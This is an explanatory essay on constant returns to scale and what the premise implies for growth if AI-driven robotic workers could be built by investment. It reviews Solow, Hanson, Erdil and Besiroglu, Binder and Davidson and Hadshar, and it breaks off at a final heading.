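# Constant returns to scale and the economics of robotic workers: what the premise does and how well it is supported

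## What constant returns to scale means

Returns to scale describe how output responds when all the inputs to production rise in the same proportion. If doubling the inputs doubles output, returns are constant. If output more than doubles, they are increasing, and if it less than doubles, they are decreasing. This textbook idea matters more now that economists and AI forecasters have begun to ask a once idle question, whether output would compound if factories could make workers. These would be robotic workers, meaning AI systems (with a machine body where the job needs one) that do a human worker's job and can be built through investment. An economy with such workers could use part of each year's output to enlarge its workforce, which would raise output the next year, and so on. Whether this growth keeps its pace or fades depends on how output responds when workers and machines increase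 together.

### Production functions and a worked example

A production function is a rule that gives the output an economy, industry or firm gets from its inputs at a given level of technology. The most familiar one takes its name from Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who fitted it to American data in the 1920s:

Y = A·L^a·K^b

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment, not money) and A is the level of technology. The exponent a is the percentage by which output rises when labour alone rises by 1%, and b is the equivalent percentage for capital. Their sum is the scale elasticity, γ, which is the percentage by which output rises when both inputs rise by 1%. HET Website's *Returns to Scale*, a reference essay on production theory, derives the general result that the scale elasticity of a production function equals the sum of the separate elasticities of its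 inputs. Returns to scale are constant if γ is 1, decreasing if it is below 1 and increasing if it is above 1.

If competition forces firms to pay each input what its last unit adds to output, the exponents also measure how income is divided. One more worker adds a·Y/L, so the total wage bill is a·Y, and a is labour's factor share, the fraction of income that goes to labour. Swan (1956), in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation*, built his growth model on this equivalence. *The Estimation of the Cobb-Douglas Function* recounts that Cobb and Douglas estimated exponents of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, close to the income shares that American workers and owners of capital received. But they had imposed constant returns before estimating anything, which forced the two exponents to add up to one. The good fit is therefore evidence about the split between labour and capital, not about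 returns to scale.

With those exponents, and units in which A is 1, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Workers | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 200 | 118.9 |
| 100 | 300 | 131.6 |
| 100 | 400 | 141.4 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 200 |

Doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling machines alone raises it by about 19%, the next hundred machines add less than 13 units, and the hundred after that add less than 10. These are diminishing returns, meaning that the gain from adding more of one input falls when the others stay fixed. They are compatible with constant returns to the two inputs together, since the extra machines add less only because there are no extra people to work them. Diminishing returns to each input are also compatible with increasing returns to both. In an example from HET Website with exponents of 0.6 and 0.7, doubling both inputs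 multiplies output by nearly 2.5, yet adding more of either input alone still brings smaller and smaller gains.

In the extreme case, if every machine needs a crew of fixed size, the economy still has constant returns to scale, because doubling both machines and crews doubles output, even though doubling the machines alone adds nothing.

### Why machines alone run out

*A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) sets out the standard model of growth by accumulation. In the model, people save a fixed fraction of output, and their savings become new capital. The labour force grows at a rate fixed outside the model, and production has constant returns to scale in labour and capital together.

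In the simplest case, where the number of workers is fixed and machines wear out, as in textbook versions of the model, growth eventually stops. If the economy in the table saves 20% of its output and 5% of its machines wear out each year, it starts by saving 20 units, of which 5 go to replacements and 15 to new machines. With 300 machines, it saves about 26 units but needs 15 for replacements, which leaves 11 for new machines. At about 635 machines, output is 159 and replacements use up all the savings of just under 32, so growth stops. If the economy saved 40% instead, it would grow until it had 1,600 machines and an output of 200.

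With a growing labour force the ceiling moves, but it doesn't go away. Solow showed that, for a Cobb-Douglas economy, output ends up growing at exactly the rate of the labour force, whatever people save, so that output per worker stays flat. Swan reached the same result in the same year and put numbers on how little thrift can do. In his example the labour force grows by 1% a year and the saving rate jumps from 5% to 10%. Growth rises to 1.4% at first and then sinks back towards 1%. (In a Cobb-Douglas economy with constant returns, output per worker can keep growing only if technology keeps improving, and Swan added that improvement from outside.)

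Whether constant returns produce this ceiling also depends on how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. In a Cobb-Douglas function the elasticity is exactly one. Below one, the scarcer input increasingly limits output. Trammell explains in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that, with labour fixed, output then approaches an upper bound even if people invest everything, because factories produce very little with hardly anyone to run them. If machines replace people easily enough and people save enough, there may be no ceiling. Solow described such a case in 1956, in which capital and income outgrow the labour force forever, even with constant returns to scale and diminishing returns to capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the elasticity in the present economy at no more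 than one, so the ceiling applies for now.

In Solow's 1956 model, the economy is tied to its population because capital cannot produce labour, as he remarked in a footnote. A theorem he had proved earlier with Paul Samuelson let every commodity help to make every other. Robotic workers would lift the 1956 restriction and make labour an accumulable input, meaning one whose stock can be increased by investment. Suppose a robotic worker costs one unit of output, as a machine does, and wears out just as fast. The economy with 100 of each saves 20 units, spends 10 on replacements and adds 5 workers and 5 machines, so both stocks grow by 5%. When it has 200 of each, it saves 40, spends 20 and adds 10 of each, which is 5% again. Growth does not slow because workers and machines increase in proportion, which prevents diminishing returns to either.

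The second 5% growth rate depends entirely on the output in the second row of the table. If 200 workers and 200 machines made only 180 units, the economy would save 36, have 16 left after replacements and grow by 4%. The growth rate would keep falling with each further doubling.

### The replication argument

The usual reason for expecting the second row to hold is that production can be copied. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes that one could double the output of computer chips by building another factory identical to the first and supplying it with identical workers and the same materials. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* extends the argument to two identical Earths, with every worker, tool and piece of land duplicated, which together must produce twice what one does.

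This is hard to dispute as stated, but the copy has to include every input. HET Website gives two examples of incomplete copies. Doubling the fishing boats in the North Sea will not double the catch, and doubling the railway lines from Paris will not double the passengers. Neither case shows decreasing returns to scale in the strict sense, because the sea and the city stay the same size. The same problem affects the common claim that big organisations grow unwieldy because their managers cannot cope, which usually treats the number of managers as a hidden fixed input. Jensen (2013), in *An Endogenously Derived AK-model of Economic Growth*, argues that this does not settle the matter, because an organisation's complexity may grow faster than its size, leaving managers overstretched even if their number doubles with everything else. That seems right for a single hierarchy, but it has less force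 against replication, which strictly describes two separate firms that never need to consult each other.

The copies must also not interfere with each other. Two Earths in space wouldn't, but two factories that draw on the same river might, in which case the river is an input that nobody copied.

Jensen also objects that copying only yields whole multiples. It gives the output of two or three plants but not of two and a half, and a plant run at half its proper size may be inefficient. He models plants that have one best size and works out what an economy can produce if it can only build whole plants. On the function he plots, the largest shortfall from strict proportionality is about 6% between one and two plants, and about 0.1% between ten and eleven. This could matter for a small firm but hardly for a national economy with many thousands of plants, at least while plants are run at their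 most efficient size.

The premise also holds technology fixed. The second chip factory uses the same design as the first, which nobody needs to invent again because any number of factories can use it at once. Jones concludes that if returns are constant to factories, workers and materials, they must be increasing to factories, workers, materials and knowledge together. Whether returns are constant or increasing therefore depends on which inputs are counted. Epoch AI describes the economy as having increasing returns for as long as technology is far from its physical limits, whereas Trammell calls constant returns a reasonable approximation. These claims are compatible because Epoch AI counts the extra innovation that a larger population brings, while Trammell holds technology fixed.

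Strictly, copying guarantees only that doubling all inputs at least doubles output. A doubled economy can always do what the original did twice over, but it may find something better. For example, a pipeline with twice the radius needs twice the steel (if the wall is no thicker) but has four times the cross-section, so an oil company with twice the steel would do better to lay one large pipe than two small ones. Lipsey (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Non-Linear Scale Effects*, regards such effects as the rule and constant returns as the exception, and holds that even firms that expand by building identical plants often don't fit a constant-returns function. The replication argument can't answer this objection, but it doesn't need to if it only has to show that output at least doubles.

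Land is the more serious gap for the robotic-worker argument. Replication shows constant returns only when land doubles too, and investment can build workers and machines but cannot double the Earth's land. Solow wrote that assuming constant returns to labour and capital "amounts to assuming that there is no scarce nonaugmentable resource like land". He pictured the theory as applying for as long as people could clear new farmland from the wilderness at roughly constant cost.

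Putting land into the formula shows what its absence was hiding:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, with a + b + c = 1

W is the quantity of land. Returns to all three inputs together are constant, as replication requires. But investment cannot increase W, so the scale elasticity for labour and capital alone is a + b, or 1 − c. Swan's example used exponents of 0.5 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.2 for land. With these values, doubling workers and machines multiplies output by 1.74. After ten doublings there are 1,024 times as many of each, but output is only 256 times as large.

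The size of the departure from constant returns depends on c, the share of natural resources in income, which Trammell and Korinek put below 5%. At 5%, doubling labour and capital multiplies output by 1.93, which is close enough to 2 for most purposes, but ten doublings multiply it by about 724 instead of 1,024. Trammell accepts constant returns to labour and capital partly because this share is so small, and he adds the condition that the economy is "not too far from current margins", which an economy that doubled every year or two would soon fail to meet.

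### One firm and the whole economy

Much of the evidence on returns to scale comes from firms and industries, but a firm can buy more of every input in a way that a whole economy cannot. A farmer who wants to double the harvest can double the workers and tractors and also take over the neighbour's fields, so that every input doubles. A manufacturer can order twice the steel and rent a second site at close to the going price, because its extra demand is tiny relative to the whole market. If a single large factory works badly, the owner can build two small ones. An estimate for such a firm that includes land and materials among the inputs may well give a γ of 1.

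The farmers in a country cannot all expand by taking over a neighbour's fields. With Swan's exponents, each farm has a γ of 1 for labour, capital and land, while the country, whose land is fixed, has a γ of 0.8 for labour and capital. Both figures are correct, because the first scales up land along with the other inputs and the second holds it fixed. An industry falls somewhere in between. Trammell points out that when one industry doubles on its own, its inputs usually become more expensive and its product cheaper. This can look like decreasing returns to the industry, but it happens mostly because the rest of the economy has not grown, and it need not happen when everything grows at once.

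Firm-level figures can also understate economy-wide returns to scale. A firm's investment may benefit other firms in ways that don't appear in its own accounts, such as through better suppliers or workers who learn a trade and then leave. Swan allowed for such spillovers and noted that they could push the combined exponents on labour and capital above one for the economy as a whole. So even if γ is 1 in every firm, the economy-wide γ for labour and capital can be above or below 1, depending on whether spillovers between firms or scarce land has the larger effect.

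## The case that robotic workers would make output compound

Economists were studying machine workers well before today's AI systems existed. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson extended the Solow model by letting computers do human jobs once they became cheap enough. He found that the economy could then double every 18 months. He assumed decreasing returns to scale, so his model is a useful starting point for seeing how much the case for compounding output depends on constant returns.

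### Hanson's 2001 model

In Hanson's simplest model, output comes from labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. Ordinary computers make people more productive, while intelligent machines replace them, so he counts labour as the total number of humans and intelligent machines. When computers are expensive, nobody builds intelligent machines. As computer prices fall, a machine doing a human's job eventually earns as much as an ordinary computer, and from then on investors build as many intelligent machines as the economy can use.

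Hanson gives labour an exponent of 0.25, other capital 0.5 and ordinary computers 0.02. These add up to 0.77, so doubling everything multiplies output by only 1.7. He wanted an economy that settles down to a steady growth rate, and he wanted his estimates to be conservative. The steady rate is:

growth = (technology growth + human labour's exponent × population growth + computers' exponent × rate of fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − exponents of capital and computers)

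The division accounts for reinvestment. Extra output pays for extra capital, which produces more output. The closer the sum of the exponents on the accumulable inputs is to 1, the less the gain shrinks from one round to the next.

Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year and computer prices halve every two years (a continuous fall of about 35% a year). Before machines can replace people, annual growth in his model is (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ 0.48, or 4.3%. Once they can, labour's exponent of 0.25 is added to computers' 0.02, and growth rises to (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ 0.23, or 45%.

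Most of that acceleration comes from cheaper computers. If computer prices stayed constant, the second calculation would give 1 ÷ 0.23, which is 4.3% again. The ability to build workers therefore adds little to growth by itself when returns are as low as 0.77. But the result is very sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raises them all by a fifth, which takes their sum to 0.92, the doubling time drops below six months. If people keep some jobs, so that human labour retains an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time rises to 27 months.

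To show that such growth was not absurd, Hanson cited an extrapolation of world economic history whose median prediction was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed, and Trammell and Korinek find no sign of faster growth in the data so far. This counts against the extrapolation but not against the model, which predicts what happens once machines can do people's jobs, not when that will be.

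### From a production function to a growth rate

With constant returns, output compounds even if technology and computer prices never change. Take the Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of α on labour and 1 − α on capital:

Y = A·L^α·K^(1−α)

Now suppose that anyone can buy a robotic worker for c dollars. Call the total value of robotic workers and capital V:

V = K + c·L

To get the most output from a given V, investors must split it so that the last dollar spent on workers adds as much as the last dollar spent on machines. A dollar of workers adds α·Y/(c·L) and a dollar of machines adds (1 − α)·Y/K. These are equal when workers make up a share α of the total value, which means that L = α·V/c and K = (1 − α)·V. Putting these into the production function gives:

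Y = A·(α/c)^α·(1 − α)^(1−α)·V

V appears once to the power α and once to the power 1 − α. These exponents add up to 1, so output is proportional to V, and the hundredth trillion dollars of investment adds as much output as the first.

If people save a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year, V grows by s·Y − δ·V. Dividing by V gives the growth rate:

g = s·A·(α/c)^α·(1 − α)^(1−α) − δ

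Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the size of the economy, so if g is positive, the economy keeps growing at that rate for as long as the assumptions hold. A higher saving rate, better technology and cheaper workers all raise g. With α at 0.7, halving c multiplies growth before depreciation by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. A higher saving rate raises growth permanently here, rather than only temporarily as in the ordinary Solow model.

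Human workers barely affect this result. In a version of the model that Trammell and Korinek base on Hanson's, each human counts the same as one robotic worker, so the human share of the workforce shrinks towards zero as the robotic workers multiply.

Trammell and Korinek add that robotic workers don't have to get cheaper for this to happen. If technology keeps raising wages while the cost of a robotic worker stays fixed, building one eventually becomes profitable, however high that cost is. In the model, full automation therefore happens eventually, provided that such a machine is possible. This does not make growth fast immediately, because g also depends on c.

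### How fast the formula says the economy would grow

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put American numbers into this model to see whether growth could exceed 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive growth". They set α at 0.7 and assume 165 million workers, $70 trillion of capital, a cost of $15,000 for each robotic worker, and GDP of $20 trillion, roughly American output in 2019 at 2017 prices.

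Dividing $20 trillion by (165 million)^0.7 × ($70 trillion)^0.3 gives an A of about 2,485. Under the formula, each dollar invested in the best mix of workers and machines then produces about $1.61 of output a year. If the economy saves 20% of its output, it grows by 32% a year before depreciation.

Erdil and Besiroglu state that growth reaches 30% if the saving rate is at least about 0.2. The small difference comes from the number of workers, which is 165 million in their table of parameters but 180 million in the appendix that derives the condition. If more workers produce the same GDP, each produces less, and in the model, robotic workers have the same lower productivity. With 180 million workers, A falls to about 2,337 and growth to 30%.

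Depreciation matters far more. Erdil and Besiroglu leave it out of the main calculation because they assume it is small compared with 30%, but their computing costs assume chips that last three years. They start from Nvidia's H100, the leading data-centre chip of 2023, which cost about $30,000 and would use another $30,000 of electricity over its life. They combine this with Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. The resulting $15,000 is the cost of running one brain-equivalent for a year, whereas c in the formula is the price of buying one. On their figures, that price is about $18,750, excluding electricity.

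At that price, and with the same saving rate of 0.2, growth before depreciation is about 28%. If a third of the robotic workers and 5% of the other capital wear out each year, depreciation subtracts 25 percentage points and leaves growth of less than 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu address this in a footnote, saying that depreciation of around 30% would require a saving rate of 0.4, which some East Asian countries have reached. That rate is also enough at the higher purchase price, where it brings growth after depreciation back to about 30%. So the model can still produce explosive growth with 2023 hardware, but it requires a saving rate about that high.

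These costs are now three years out of date. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of a given amount of computing halves every two and a half years. If that trend held, their $15,000 would have fallen to about $6,500 by 2026. The table shows growth before depreciation for different costs, with a saving rate of 0.2 and 165 million workers.

| Cost of a robotic worker | What the figure stands for | Growth before depreciation |
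|---|---|---|
| $6,500 | The 2023 figure after three more years of falling prices | 58% |
| $15,000 | Erdil and Besiroglu's figure | 32% |
| $115,000 | The same, plus a $100,000 robot body | 7.7% |
| $150,000 | A brain that needs ten times as much computing | 6.4% |

Erdil and Besiroglu leave the cost of robot bodies out of their calculation, but they note that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000, and they expect that price to fall as production grows. The last row uses a higher estimate from Carlsmith. With that estimate, they agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The cost of a robotic worker could therefore matter more than any plausible dispute about returns to scale.

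Chip prices would also rise if everyone wanted to buy robotic workers at once. If Americans saved 20% of GDP and spent it all on workers at $15,000 each, they would order 267 million in the first year. Trammell and Korinek estimate that software as efficient as the brain could run about 10 million virtual researchers on all the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026. That stock has been doubling roughly every ten months, and at that rate it would take about four years to be large enough to run 267 million. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they ignore the effect of demand on prices.

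Slow construction would also reduce growth. Erdil and Besiroglu add investment delays to a simplified version of the model and say that growth falls only a little. But in their equations, long delays reduce growth by more than that. Growth of 30% falls to 23% if investment takes a year to close half the gap to its target, and to 19% if it takes two years.

### How much equipment each worker needs

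The formula also relies on the Cobb-Douglas function in conditions very unlike today's. An American worker now has about $424,000 of capital to work with, while a robotic worker that costs $15,000 has only about $6,400 in the model's best mix. Robotic workers are so cheap compared with machines and buildings that the best mix has many of them, each with little equipment.

To reach this mix with its existing $70 trillion of capital, the economy would need nearly 11 billion workers. Output would then be about 19 times its present level. Until that point, the economy would grow faster than its steady rate of 32%, because adding workers to an economy full of equipment is so productive at first.

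A factory or building site probably could not run with so little equipment per worker. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between workers and capital. The formula uses an elasticity of 1, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy elsewhere in their paper. If the production function has constant returns and matches today's output and income shares, an elasticity of 0.87 lowers growth before depreciation from 32% to about 25%, and 0.45 lowers it to about 10%. If every robotic worker needed the full $424,000 of equipment, growth would be 5.5%.

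These economies all have constant returns to scale, and their growth rate before depreciation stays steady as they expand. Constant returns therefore support the claim that output would compound, but they don't determine how fast. Estimating the rate requires evidence about what workers and machines cost and how much equipment production needs. For this reason, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from data on American industry to estimate that output could double roughly every year.

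### Slowing, steady and accelerating growth

If returns are not constant, the growth rate changes as the economy gets bigger. Suppose that the stocks of workers and machines both become N times as large. Their total value is also N times as large, but output is N^γ times as large, where γ is the scale elasticity. Output per dollar of stock, and with it the growth rate of the stock before depreciation, therefore changes by a factor of:

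N^γ ÷ N = N^(γ−1)

The effect is small over one doubling of the stock. With a γ of 0.9, the growth rate before depreciation falls by 7%, for example from 30% to 28%. Over a 1,000-fold expansion, which is about ten doublings, the rate halves with a γ of 0.9 and doubles with a γ of 1.1. The next table shows an economy whose stock starts out growing at 30% a year, with no depreciation.

| Scale elasticity | Growth rate after a 1,000-fold expansion | Years needed for that expansion |
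|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15% | 33 |
| 1 | 30% | 23 |
| 1.1 | 60% | 17 |

With constant returns the economy grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time, while with decreasing returns each doubling takes longer than the last, though the economy can still become enormous. Depreciation makes the slowdown worse, because the same percentage of the stock wears out every year however little the stock produces. If that percentage is 10%, net growth in the economy with a γ of 0.9 starts at 20% a year and falls to 5% after a 1,000-fold expansion. Growth stops when the stock reaches about 59,000 times its original size, or 243 times if γ is 0.8.

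With increasing returns, each doubling of output takes less time than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu prove that output then reaches infinity in a finite time, about 33 years for the third economy in the table. No real economy can do this, so the model must stop applying before then. Other mechanisms, such as automated research, can produce the same acceleration. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the mechanism is the data that production generates.

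Exponential growth that lasts forever requires a γ of exactly 1, which can look suspiciously convenient. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson discusses the general objection that growth models often produce steady growth only if some parameter takes one exact value, with no particular reason why it should. Constant returns have a better defence than most such assumptions, because the replication argument gives a reason for γ to equal 1, at least if land doubles too. Those who expect rapid growth from robotic workers also don't need it to last forever. With a γ of 0.98, growth before depreciation would be only 13% lower after a 1,000-fold expansion, so a value near 1 is enough for a couple of decades of very fast growth.

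### Trammell's two reasons

Trammell gives two reasons for thinking γ is near 1 when technology is fixed. One is that only a small share of income goes to natural resources. If that share is 5% and nothing else departs from constant returns, γ for labour and capital is 0.95. A 1,000-fold expansion would then reduce growth before depreciation by 29%, for instance from 30% to 21%, if the share stayed at 5%.

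Trammell's other reason concerns specialisation, which could push γ above 1 because a doubled world would have room for more specialised firms and workers. Opening trade between two similar countries should have much the same effect, since it doubles the market available to each country's firms. Trammell observes that opening trade doesn't raise output in either country very much, and concludes that the gains from further specialisation are weak.

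The income share is the better evidence, because under competition it directly measures the exponent on natural resources. The trade comparison is rougher, because removing the remaining barriers between similar countries adds less than a whole second economy would. Such countries usually trade with each other already, and distance and language still separate their markets. Both describe the economy as it is now, so they are weak evidence about the tenth doubling.

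Growth could stay rapid despite a small shortfall from constant returns if technology kept improving. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a fixed resource that always earns 5% of income, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological improvement, so a 1% annual improvement would sustain 20% annual growth. Hanson's formula also divides the rate of technology growth by the shortfall. His value of 0.23 multiplies that rate by about four, and a value of 0.05 would multiply it by 20.

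### More output and more output per person

Erdil and Besiroglu say that they "do not strongly endorse" the conclusions of their calculation, partly because it counts total output regardless of who would use it. Doubling the world's population might eventually double world output, but if the extra people did not speed up technological progress, income per person would stay the same. Robotic workers do not count as people with incomes of their own, so they would produce explosive growth in the ordinary sense only if each human consumed far more. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could be harder than making more of everything for more people, especially if AI could not speed up research.

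Output per worker and output per human can differ greatly, even in their own numbers. Output per worker is about $121,000 in the present economy. In the model's steady state with $15,000 robotic workers, it is about $34,500 because each worker has so little equipment, and it stays there however large the economy becomes. But output per human keeps rising, because the number of robotic workers grows while the number of humans does not. Similarly, in Hanson's model, wages and output per intelligent machine fall quickly, but human incomes can still rise quickly if people keep a constant fraction of all capital.

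It is less clear whether people could use so much output without new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that living standards already vary widely within rich countries, and that raising everyone to the level of the wealthiest residents would increase GDP by orders of magnitude without new inventions. This is a fair answer for goods such as bigger houses, better food and private tuition. It works less well for goods whose supply cannot grow, such as a house by a particular beach, and it no longer applies once everyone lives as the richest do now. At 30% annual growth, output would increase 100-fold in less than 18 years.

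## Estimates of how fast an automated economy could copy itself

Models like Erdil and Besiroglu's add up every lathe, road and power station into one quantity of capital. This hides the fact that, to double, an economy has to make the particular things that production uses. Steelmaking takes ore and electricity, for example, and machine-building takes steel. Input-output tables track these links by recording what each industry buys from every other industry in a given year. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau now collects the figures every five years, and the latest tables cover 2017.

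### A two-industry economy

Suppose an economy makes only machines and materials, and labour is free. Each machine contains 2 tonnes of materials. Making one machine a year occupies one installed machine, and making one tonne of materials a year occupies half a machine. Each year, 10% of all machines wear out. The table shows what happens if the economy starts with 100 machines and divides them in different ways between making machines and making materials.

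| Machines making machines | Machines making materials | New machines | Growth after replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 40% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 10% |

In the top row most of the materials go unused, and in the bottom row most of the machine-builders have no materials. An even split wastes nothing and gives 40% growth, the fastest these recipes allow. This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, named after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how to calculate it. Next year the economy has 140 machines, splits them 70 and 70, and grows by 40% again.

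With hundreds of industries the logic is the same, but finding the best split takes matrix algebra:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of an industry's output, A lists the goods used up, D the goods that replace worn-out capital, and B the capital needed. In the equation, everything produced goes into current production, replacement or expansion. The von Neumann rate is the value of g for which the equation holds with positive output in every industry.

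In the example, new machines start work at the end of the year. If they started as soon as they were finished, growth would compound within the year, and a rate of 0.4 would mean annual growth of 49%. Binder states his rates in this second way.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculates the von Neumann rate in the first part of his online essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses 398 industries from the 2017 tables. Government estimates of equipment and structures are available only for about 70 broader groups, so he assigns each industry its group's capital intensity. He adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities, which brings the total stock to about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year, and structures lose 2–4%.

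If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, this economy could grow at 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. To account for the cost of robotic workers, Binder adds an industry that makes robot bodies and another that runs data centres. A $30,000 body works almost around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130. Every other industry then needs computing in proportion to its wage bill, and robots in proportion to the part of its wage bill spent on physical work.

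These costs lower the rate only to 0.56. If they were ten times as high, the rate would fall to 0.33 and the doubling time would rise to 2.1 years. That fall of about 40% is significant, although Binder writes elsewhere that a tenfold increase in cost would not affect growth significantly. The higher cost is plausible for robot bodies, since he puts the current price of a humanoid robot in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

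Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply growth of only 5.5% a year if each robotic worker needs as much equipment as an American worker has now. Part of the gap between this and Binder's faster estimate comes from saving, because Binder's economy reinvests everything, while Erdil and Besiroglu's saves 20%. Most of the rest comes from what the economy makes. Binder notes in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that most of America's roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets is in sectors such as housing, commercial property, retail and healthcare, which are much larger than the fastest-growing economy would need. In that economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robots and data centres together make up about 2%.

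### Delays, consumption and other countries

Binder also varies how many hours plants run. Running them around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance, raises the rate that includes robot and computing costs from 0.56 to 0.79. Construction delays lower it, because materials tied up in an unfinished factory produce nothing. If buildings come into use a year after the economy commits the materials, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.60, and with a two-year delay it falls to 0.49. These delays are average waits, so they correspond to building times about twice as long.

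A simple one-industry model in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains why delays hurt a fast economy most. If capital would grow at a rate a without delays, and each new unit takes T years to start work, the actual rate is the g that satisfies:

g = a·e^(−g·T)

If a is 0.8 and the delay is one year, g is about 0.49. Doubling a to 1.6 raises g only to about 0.75, because a year's delay holds back growth more when the economy is growing faster.

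The next table adds Binder's assumptions one at a time. The delays average one month for equipment and six months for structures.

| Assumptions added in turn | Plants run as now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Robot and computing costs | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Delays | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 |

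The last row gives doubling times of about three years and just over two years. These come from a standard model in which people weigh consumption now against consumption later and choose to reinvest about half of what they could. Binder says people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, an economy that reinvested only a fifth would grow at 0.09 to 0.12 a year, allowing for delays, and double in six to eight years.

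Binder expects much higher saving because countries and companies that reinvested less would fall behind their rivals. This is plausible for an arms race, but it is a prediction about politics, and input-output tables provide no evidence about it. Vasco Grilo made a similar point on the Effective Altruism Forum when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. He thought Binder's analyses showed that an "industrial explosion" was possible but provided very little evidence about how likely it was.

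To check that the result doesn't depend on American data, Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He excludes Ireland, where profit-shifting by multinationals inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look faulty. Results for the other 16 range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The United States figure is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. German and French industry use broadly similar methods, so much of the spread may come from how statisticians value capital. Binder could not find reliable figures for China.

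### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies once an economy has the right mix of industries, and no present economy has it. In the second part of the paper, Binder estimates how long getting to that mix would take. A simulated planner moves investment between 71 industries to reach fast growth as soon as possible, without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level.

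Machinery and metals output double within months, because both industries are small today compared with what rapid growth needs. Energy takes longest, because it is already a large industry, so the planner has less spare output to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy output as his measure of the economy's size. With robot and computing costs included, energy output doubles after 4.3 years if plants run as they do now and after 2.4 years if they run around the clock. The next doubling takes 1.9 and 1.4 years respectively. Tearing down unneeded buildings for parts would save a few months at most, since people still use most buildings and the parts of a house are little help in building a factory.

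If the round-the-clock case also includes half-year delays and a saving rate of 50%, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3 years. With a saving rate of 30% and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

A low initial investment rate has a limited effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler calculation, investors divert a fixed share of GDP each year to a separate, fully automated industrial sector that reinvests all its output. Diverting 13% doubles total output in about five years, and diverting only 0.1% still doubles it in about twelve, because the sector grows mostly by reinvesting its own output.

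These times are measured from the day machines can do all the work and investors know it. Binder acknowledges that real investors might be slow to start and early automated construction might be slower than he assumes. But an economy about to reach full automation would probably have built many of the necessary factories already.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar figure with much less data. It estimates that the number of robots could at first double about once a year with present physical technology, if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

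The preferred method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing had a value added of $2.6 trillion in 2022 and used $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce the value of that capital. Shortening this to one year or less depends mainly on the assumption that very capable AI managers would make the same equipment two to four times as productive.

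Value added leaves out the materials and power that factories buy. A manufacturing sector that copied itself would also need new mines and power stations, so the method works only if these suppliers need about as much capital per dollar of value added as manufacturers do, but power stations need far more. Binder's tables account for this by including the suppliers' capital.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would earn $240,000 a year, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years, because the robots would soon have to build new factories instead of renting existing ones, and building quickly is expensive. It then shortens the estimate to about a year or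 less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers who account for part of a robot's cost.

The time a robot takes to pay for itself is a poor estimate of how long an automated economy would take to copy itself. The payback calculation values a robot's work at today's wages, which are high because human workers are scarce, and robotic workers would end that scarcity. In Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes more than a year to double. Davidson and Hadshar also trust the payback method less than the other method.

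The agreement between the two teams is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had worked independently. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their preferred method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both teams also rely on the US government's capital statistics. Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough, and at one point give the doubling time as "a few years" instead of one year.

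### How many robots factories make now

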